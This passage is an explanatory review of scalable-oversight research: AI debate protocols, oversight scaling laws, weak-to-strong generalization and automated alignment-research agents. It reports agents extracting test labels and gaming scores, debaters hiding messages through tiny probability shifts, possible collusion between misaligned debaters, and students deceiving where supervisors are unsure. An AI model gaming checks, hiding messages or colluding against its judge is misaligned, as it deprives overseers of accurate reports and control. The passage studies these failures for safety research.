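The first term is the chance that no draw beats the solution, and the second is the chance that every draw is worse. With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite wins 18% of the time. The team optimised the critic in the same way, by favouring the critiques that lowered the generator's score the most.

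On programming tasks without a critic, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary prompted critic reversed the drop. On visual puzzles, selection helped even without a critic, and a critic and rebuttal helped further. On formal proofs, giving the generator more room to think worked better than adding debate rounds. In all three domains, optimising the critic barely changed the generator's accuracy.

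In DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not learn alongside the generator was no better than no critic. The results may differ because selection only picks among answers the model already gives to one question, while reinforcement learning can find a trick that works on every question and repeat it. A critic that never changes can't adapt to that trick. The selection study was also small, with 28 questions in the main analysis, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

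### Flaws that nobody can find

In these experiments, a judge could read the full solution to each mathematics problem. For larger tasks, debaters have to split an argument into parts and let the judge examine only one, so a dishonest debater can hide a flaw in the others. Barnes and Christiano had warned that such a debater can build an argument too large for anyone to find its flaw. Researchers now call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

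For example, suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal the factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides all the possible values of its smallest factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that exactly one of those claims is false but can't tell which, and under the original rules it has to choose one to dispute. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing correctly, and if it does, it has to guess again when the debater splits that range into smaller ones.

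*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that arguments like this arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so a model in training might well discover them.

One answer, from 2024, is *doubly-efficient debate*, so called because neither the debaters nor the judge need an unrealistic amount of computing power. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out a version for arguments that rest on uncertain human judgments:

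1. The debater defending a claim takes its argument one step at a time, and states the probability that the next step comes out as yes.
2. Both debaters contribute to a random number that neither controls. That number and the stated probability settle the step.
3. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and say that the stated probability is wrong. The judge then samples human judgments about that step alone and rules on the dispute.
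4. If the opponent never objects, the last step is the verdict.

The debater can't hide a flaw because it has to write out every step in a form that people could judge. This requirement is also the main drawback, since for a large change to a program, the debater would have to document why every piece of the code works. The proof also assumes that small errors in the human judgments have only proportionally small effects on the conclusion. Even when that effect is no larger than the errors themselves, the constants in the proof require roughly 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, so the theorem describes how the work grows but doesn't provide a usable procedure.

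*Prover-estimator debate*, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, still splits a claim into subclaims but changes who has to find the flaw. A prover divides the claim, and an estimator gives each subclaim a probability. The prover must then pick one probability and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins. In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 subclaims a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor lies either, so it can't say which probability is wrong.

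By the theorem, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using about as much computation as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly. An argument that a number is prime because each range of possible factors contains none would fail this test, even if the number is prime. Lowering the probability of each subclaim from 100% to 99.9% is enough to undermine the conclusion, and the prover could hardly demonstrate so small an error. The prover would have to find a stable argument instead. If none exists, the protocol rejects a true claim, which is the safer mistake if the overseer can do without the answer.

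In July 2026 Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error that their original definition of stability had caused in the main theorem. The practical evidence so far is discouraging. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), were the first to run the protocol with reinforcement learning, using long-text reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report that the incentives failed even though the rewards closely followed the theory's assumptions.

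### Steering towards the judge's blind spots

Both protocols depend on people giving good answers to the small questions that remain at the end. If people are wrong about 1% of the questions they normally see, and trained debaters steer every dispute to a question in that 1%, the judge will be wrong every time.

Geoffrey Irving, writing for the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), proposed a partial fix in May 2025. The opponent may choose up to a fraction ε of all possible questions in advance and replace the human answers to them with its own. If a false claim depends on questions that people get wrong, the opponent can correct those answers. A claim then wins only if the argument for it holds up under any set of errors of that size. But the opponent can also replace right answers with wrong ones, so it can defeat true claims that depend on a few crucial questions.

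Irving points out that the fraction depends heavily on which set of questions it refers to. An error rate measured on everyday questions is a poor guide to the error rate on the strange ones that trained debaters may end up arguing over. One reader asked how to measure ε where no answer key exists. Irving suggested having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions, or raising ε until the protocol stops being useful and then lowering it slightly.

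Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far rhetoric can move human judges. They had 369 people each read a debate between language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side's speeches were longer, full of jargon, built around an early anchor or based on fallacies, while the facts of the case stayed the same. These styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), so the correct side did about 17 points worse when the dishonest debater used them than when the honest debater did. The team kept only speeches that swayed at least one of six language models, so typical rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

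Speaking order mattered even more. Judges chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side arguing for that answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. An overseer can cancel this effect by running each debate in both orders, but has no equally simple defence against rhetoric. Only 30% of people who read a manipulated debate could tell afterwards which side had used rhetoric.

In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, the cognitive scientist Voudouris (2026) proposed replacing the single judge with a jury. Juries help when jurors make different mistakes, but amplify the mistakes they share. Suppose nine jurors vote independently. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If the question touches a common misconception and each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 27% of the time. Debaters who can choose the question will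 look for one that touches a common misconception, and on those questions a jury does worse than a single judge.

Juries of language models improve little on a single model, even without trained debaters, because the models make many of the same errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three models beat its best member by 0.06 points.

### Correct verdicts with a hidden purpose

A debater can also follow the rules and win with a true claim while using the debate to pursue another goal. In an example from Holland and colleagues, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but it also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance, which nobody has asked about. Several sets of true evidence would prove that the bridge is unsafe, so the debater picks the one that also suggests poor maintenance.

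Milgrom and Roberts's remedy of treating omissions as bad news doesn't work here, because the judge doesn't know that the debater has a second aim.

Holland and colleagues analyse this in the doubly-efficient protocol, where the debater can shift each stated probability slightly. Each shift is too small for the opponent to challenge, but together they carry a message. Suppose a debate has 10,000 steps, each with an even chance of a yes. If the debater raises every probability by one percentage point when a secret fact is true and lowers it by one point when it is false, a reader who counts the yeses can guess the fact correctly about 98% of the time. The information grows with the number of steps and with the square of the shift, until the reader has learned the whole secret.

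The repair lets the opponent challenge the average error over a window of recent steps as well as the error in a single step. The smallest detectable shift is inversely proportional to the square root of the window's length, so a window of 10,000 steps exposes shifts about 100 times smaller than a single step does. However, the judge has to check many more steps, and the guarantee covers only shifts in a constant direction. A debater could keep the average error near zero by raising some probabilities and lowering others in a pattern known to whoever reads the transcript.

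### Oversight as the capability gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how the chance of successful oversight falls as the untrusted model gets further ahead. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an adversary, and rated every model in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If G is the overseer's score in a game and H is the adversary's,

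P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

They then fitted lines relating the scores in each game to the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena ratings. The table gives their estimates for an adversary rated 400 points above the overseer.

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
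| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks far safer than the other games only because a judge that guesses is right half the time. At this gap, debate makes the judge less than two percentage points more accurate than guessing.

These figures already assume the best use of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time.

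Some of the debate results are encouraging. On the main set of questions, stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. But the researchers only prompted these debaters to argue and did not train them against the judge. DeepMind's lone generator learned to fool its judge during a single training run, so a gap measured before training may be a poor guide to the result afterwards.

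The estimates also assume that the two debaters oppose each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could easily cooperate to fool the judge, who would then take the critic's silence as support for a false answer. They therefore propose debate mainly as a way to train models that do not yet collude, and would use it to monitor suspect models only after such training.

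## Training a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels

Debate training tries to make a weak judge's verdicts more reliable. A developer could instead train a strong model to reproduce the verdicts as they are, and count on it not to learn all the mistakes. The judge is then the model's supervisor, and also the unreliable source. Researchers call the supervisor's answers *weak labels* because some of them are wrong. If the trained model, or *student*, becomes more accurate than its supervisor, researchers call the result *weak-to-strong generalization*.

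The usual measure of success is again the performance gap recovered (PGR), with the supervisor's own accuracy as the baseline:

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and a copy of the same strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is (70 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the wrong labels did no harm, and a negative PGR means the student is worse than its supervisor.

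### The 2023 experiments

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model that knows far more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used small language models in place of human supervisors. They finetuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new questions, and finetuned a larger model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest.

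| Task | PGR from plain finetuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes/no language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | A loss that rewards confidence |
| Best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, up to 0.4 or more when the gap was small | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the last |
| Which of two chatbot replies people prefer | About 0.1, rarely above 0.2 | Extra training on the conversations without preference labels |

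Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by the smallest margin when modeling people's preferences, where the PGR was 0.1. This task was the closest to practice, since developers use preference models to train chat assistants. The result therefore suggests that ordinary human feedback would work poorly on much stronger models.

The confidence loss replaces each weak label with a mixture:

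target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

For the largest students, α rises to 0.75 early in training. If the weak label gives a 30% chance of yes but the student predicts yes as more likely, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which favours the student's prediction over the weak label. The rounding threshold moves so that half of each batch counts as yes, which keeps the student from giving the same answer to every question. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than plain finetuning for smaller students, and it suits only questions with a few possible answers.

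The gain came mainly from copying fewer errors. Under plain finetuning, students often agreed with their supervisor at a higher rate than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes/no questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the student must repeat the supervisor's mistakes on at least 10% of the questions. Copying also increased during training. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR on the language benchmarks, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

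Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but this encouraging trend may not last. The researchers suspect that their students were bad at predicting a small model's mistakes, whereas a future model that has read a great deal of human writing could be very good at predicting people's mistakes. To test that case, they added the supervisor's label to every question, which made copying trivial. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

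### Which errors the student learns

A student can be more accurate than its supervisor because it learns from many labels. Suppose the questions fall into 20 kinds, all questions of one kind have the same answer, and the student can tell the kinds apart. The supervisor labels 100 questions of each kind and is right 75% of the time. If its errors are random, roughly 75 of the 100 labels for each kind are right, and a student that learns the most common label for each kind gets every question right. If the supervisor is instead always right about 15 kinds and always wrong about the other five, the student learns the same mistakes and is also right 75% of the time.

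Averaging can also make things worse. A supervisor that is right on a random 40% of every kind of question would produce a student that is always wrong. The supervisor's overall accuracy therefore matters less than whether it is right more often than not on each kind of question the student can distinguish.

Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that read a language model's activations. The supervisor could use only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's errors, and it ended up almost no more accurate than the supervisor. They then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original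 accuracy, so it had removed the random errors but kept the supervisor's bias.

### A bound on the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version for questions whose answers are numbers. They measure error as the average squared distance from the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared distance between the student's answers and the weak labels after training. Under their assumptions,

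student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

In other words, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to match the labels.

Suppose the student can't tell two questions apart, so it has to give both the same answer. The correct answer to both is 10. Training the student to minimise squared error makes it give the average of the two weak labels.

| Supervisor | Weak labels | Student's answer to both | Supervisor's error | Misfit | Student's error |
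|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 and 8 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 13 and 13 | 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 14 and 6 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

The proof treats the weak labels, the student's answers and the truth as the corners of a triangle. Training picks the pattern of answers nearest to the weak labels, out of all those the student can produce. The theorem assumes that the truth is one of these patterns and that any blend of two possible patterns is also possible. Moving the student's answers slightly towards the truth therefore gives another possible pattern, which cannot be closer to the weak labels because training already picked the nearest one. So the angle at the student's corner is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the weak labels to the truth is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, which are the misfit and the student's error.

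The assumption about blends holds when training adjusts only a model's last linear layer. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. Where the assumption fails, the paper gives a result for blends of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

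Supervisor B's errors are consistent, and the student can reproduce their pattern exactly. The misfit in the bound is therefore zero, and the student inherits the whole error. A hostile supervisor that knew which patterns the student could represent would confine its errors to those patterns, so that none of the errors averaged out. Greater capacity does not in itself protect the student, because a student flexible enough to fit any set of labels would, with enough training, match the weak labels perfectly and do no better than its supervisor.

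An overseer can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, but can safely use it to gauge progress only if the student is able to represent the truth. Suppose A's labels, 14 and 8, were correct. The misfit would still be 9, but the student's answer of 11 would increase the error by 9 instead of reducing it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that an overseer cannot distinguish such cases with any amount of unlabelled data. In their example, two possible truths fit everything the overseer can observe, and training the student lowers the error by 3 under one and raises it by 1 under the other.

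### When the student's data differs from the supervisor's

Photographs usually show cows in pasture and camels in desert, so a classifier may learn the background instead of the animal. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what happens when a supervisor has learned such a shortcut. They separately varied the share of unusual examples, such as cows in deserts, in the supervisor's training data and in the data it labelled for the student.

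In the theory, which covers linear models, the student beats its supervisor whenever untypical examples make up the same share of both models' data and there are enough weak labels. As the two shares move apart, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference, and it can disappear even with unlimited data. For instance, if untypical examples made up 40% of the supervisor's data but 10% of the student's, the student could end up worse than its supervisor when typical and untypical examples differ sharply.

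Experiments on four sets of images showed the same pattern. When the supervisor had learned from mostly typical images, giving the student a balanced set reduced its gain over the supervisor, which a developer might not expect. The supervisor had not changed, so the smaller gain meant that the student did worse. This is probably because the supervisor is least reliable on images it has rarely seen, so a balanced set contains more bad labels.

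Liu and colleagues then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises the student less for confidently disagreeing with a weak label. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons without anyone having to mark which images were atypical.

The supervisor may also have to label material unlike its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues had an old image classifier, AlexNet, label photographs to train a much stronger model. On ordinary photographs, the PGR was about 0.6. When the photographs were corrupted, for example by noise or blur, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

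Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how far to rely on each:

1. Find the examples on which all the supervisors agree, and train the student on those, giving every supervisor equal weight.
2. Move to the full set of examples, with the weighted average of the supervisors' answers as the label.
3. Alternate between adjusting the weights and adjusting the student, so that each fits the other better.

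The initial agreement matters because an untrained student would otherwise favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble it. On wildlife, hospital and satellite images from new places or times, the average PGR was 0.02 with plain finetuning, 0.10 with three equally weighted supervisors, and 0.16 with RAVEN. RAVEN did better on product reviews, where PGR for one pair of models rose from 0.30 to 0.86, though the whole performance gap there was only 4.4 percentage points.

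RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate supervisor, without access to ground-truth labels. But like other methods that judge sources by agreement, it fails if the supervisors share a mistake, because the student learns that mistake in the first step. The supervisors in the main tests differed only in their random starting values, so the experiments provide little evidence about how RAVEN would handle people who share a misconception.

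### Choosing which labels to trust

An overseer with correct labels for a related task can learn to recognise which of the supervisor's labels are wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether each of the supervisor's answers was right, using the supervisor's activations at the end of the answer. They trained it on one set of questions, applied it to another in the same format, and kept only the labels it rated most likely to be right. On general-knowledge questions, about 98% of the labels they kept were right, compared with about half of all the supervisor's labels.

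The table shows results for OLMo 2 13B, a student whose supervisor had 1 billion parameters and answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery", which uses the untrained student as the baseline instead of the supervisor. The PGR column was calculated from their figures with the usual formula.

| Student's training | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
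| None | 73.8% | 0% | 0.81 |
| Randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 0.83 |
| Most trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Correct labels | 81.2% | 100% | 1.00 |

By either measure, the trusted labels were almost as good as correct ones. But the first row shows that PGR can be misleading, since a student that can already answer most of the questions scores 0.81 before training on its supervisor's labels. A study that reports a high PGR should also report the student's performance without that training.

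In chess, some students trained on trusted labels beat those trained on the puzzles' official solutions, by 44.1% to 39.9% for the largest student. Some of the supervisor's "wrong" moves were better than the official ones. But replacing them with the official moves lowered the score by only half a point, so most of the benefit came from which puzzles the method kept.

The predictor worked less well when the format of the task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also uses the supervisor's activations, which an overseer cannot read if the supervisor is a person.

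### The best supervisor may not be the most accurate

In the earlier table, supervisor C is the least accurate of the three but produces a perfect student, because its errors cancel when the student averages them. An overseer would naturally pick supervisor B, which has the smallest error, and would get the worst student.

Li and Cai prove that this can happen whenever a linear student learns from several supervisors. In one comparison, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both cases, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting, measured by how much the student's error exceeds what it would be with correct labels. Methods that infer supervisors' accuracy from their agreement, such as the Dawid-Skene model, therefore estimate the wrong quantity for choosing weights, even when their estimates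 are good.

It is safer to train a separate student on each supervisor's labels and compare the students, rather than the supervisors, on a few questions with known answers. Li and Cai show that the expected loss from choosing the weights imperfectly is at most proportional to the number of supervisors minus one, divided by the number of correct labels, regardless of the student's size. These results cover squared error and linear learners, and all the experiments used synthetic data. In one simulation, the supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student when errors pointed in all directions equally, and 0.34 when they had more structure. Nobody knows yet which case is closer to real language models.

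### Anthropic's automated researchers

Weak-to-strong training is a convenient problem to give AI agents because an experimenter who has the correct labels can score every attempt automatically. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which agents worked on this problem, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

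Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, running their own experiments and sharing the results on a forum. Their best method reached 0.97, and the work cost about $18,000 in total. The same method, with only its settings retuned, scored 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. Another of their methods scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on code.

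The agents needed correct labels to find these methods, although the methods do not require them. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they chose methods by how well the methods scored on the test questions. An overseer could use the finished methods on questions that nobody can answer, but could not repeat the search with those questions.

The agents also found shortcuts that the researchers had not anticipated. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor. On code, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. Others tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Some extracted the test labels by changing a single prediction and seeing whether the score went up or down. Anthropic says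 it detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the abuse only when agents were allowed around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

One method was then tested on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, not 0.97.

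### Two of the agents' methods

The method that went to production treats the supervisor as a noisy channel, much as the error table does for a biased advisor, but it estimates the error rates without correct labels:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders of the replies. The average result is a first guess at the answer, or *prior*.
2. Record how confident the supervisor is, how steady the strong model's answers are across prompts, and whether the two models agree.
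3. Estimate the supervisor's sensitivity and false-positive rate as functions of these features, choosing the values that make the observed weak labels most probable.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the weak label, and soften the resulting probabilities.
5. Train the student on them, re-estimate the error rates with the student's predictions, and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

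Suppose the strong model gives reply X a 70% chance of being better than reply Y, but the supervisor prefers Y. If the supervisor is right 90% of the time on such questions, whichever reply is better, the chance that X is better falls to 21%. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the chance falls to 61%, and at 50% accuracy it stays at 70%. If the supervisor is right only 20% of the time, its vote for Y raises the chance that X is better to 90%. The method can therefore reverse the votes of a supervisor that is usually wrong, as well as give less weight to those of a noisy one.

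The quality of the estimates depends on the prior. The method learns where the supervisor errs largely by comparing the supervisor's labels with the strong model's opinions, and on the production data those opinions were too weak to correct anything. Wen and colleagues suspect that letting the model reason before choosing would have helped. A strong model that gave false opinions on purpose would be a worse problem, because the method would estimate that an honest supervisor was unreliable and override its labels.

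Another method, with a PGR of 0.93, gets most of its information from the student. It starts with contrast-consistent search, which searches a model's activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones but doesn't identify which side is true.

1. Train a consistency probe on each layer of the strong model, using both orders of each pair of replies, and keep the layer with the lowest loss.
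2. Choose the sign of the probe that agrees with the weak labels on most examples.
3. Give an example a high weight if the probe and the supervisor agree on it, and a very low weight if they disagree. Resample the training set using these weights, and train the student on it once.
4. Make small random changes to the student's weights and keep moving in directions that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places.
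5. Repeat with 16 random seeds, discard the extreme predictions and average the rest.

The supervisor can determine the probe's sign if it beats chance and its mistakes are unrelated to the probe's, just as a trusted advisor can determine the sign for a group. But this doesn't help if the probe has found a feature other than truth. Step 4 doesn't help either, because a student that always preferred the longer reply would get a perfect score. The 0.93 result shows that the student did not learn such a feature on the chat data, where the agents could check each attempt against the true PGR.

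### A student that disobeys where its supervisor is unsure

All these methods assume that the student departs from the weak labels because its own answers are more accurate. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked in *Super(ficial)-alignment* whether it might also depart from them where its supervisor can't detect the difference. They call this *weak-to-strong deception*.

A weak model taught a stronger one to tell the more harmless of two replies. In some runs the student also had a conflicting goal. It either received an extra reward for harmful choices or trained on examples of helpfulness at the same time. The team compared it with a student that had no conflicting goal, and collected the questions that only the conflicted student got wrong. It counted a question as known to a model if that model, trained on correct labels, gave the right answer at least 75% confidence. Then

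deception score = newly wrong answers that the strong model knows and the weak one does not / all newly wrong answers

If the conflict causes 50 new errors and 20 of them are on questions that only the strong model has the knowledge to answer, the score is 40%. Such errors appeared in almost every experiment, with models from GPT-2 up to Llama 3 70B, and the score rose with the gap between the models. Using a medium-sized model as an intermediate supervisor reduced the score only slightly.

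The score alone doesn't show that the student departed from the supervisor's labels selectively. If only the strong model could correctly answer 40% of the questions at risk, errors scattered at random would also give a score of 40%. That share and the score would both tend to grow as the supervisor got weaker.

For the version with a reward for harmful choices, the training rule offers another explanation. The weak labels are probabilities, and the extra reward has half the weight of the supervisor's label and applies only when the student already leans towards the harmful reply. If the weak label gives the harmless reply probability w, a student that leans towards the harmful reply does best by giving the harmless one probability w/1.5. This is below one half only if w is below 0.75, which is also the study's threshold for what the weak model knows. The rule therefore lets the student settle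 on a harmful answer exactly where the supervisor is unsure, even if the student has no idea what the supervisor knows. Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with other thresholds and with the helpfulness examples, to which this calculation doesn't directly apply, although any competing goal can easily outweigh an uncertain label there too.

The experiment shows that a second goal can do damage where the supervisor is least able to see it. It doesn't show whether a student with its own aims would deliberately seek out those places. Such a student would be hard to detect, because a good student also disagrees with the weak labels when it improves on its supervisor. PGR would not reveal it either. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 79% has a PGR of 0.95, whether it lost the last point through scattered mistakes or by lying on the 1% of questions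 where a lie would do the most harm. An overseer who checked 100 questions at random would have a 37% chance of missing all the lies.
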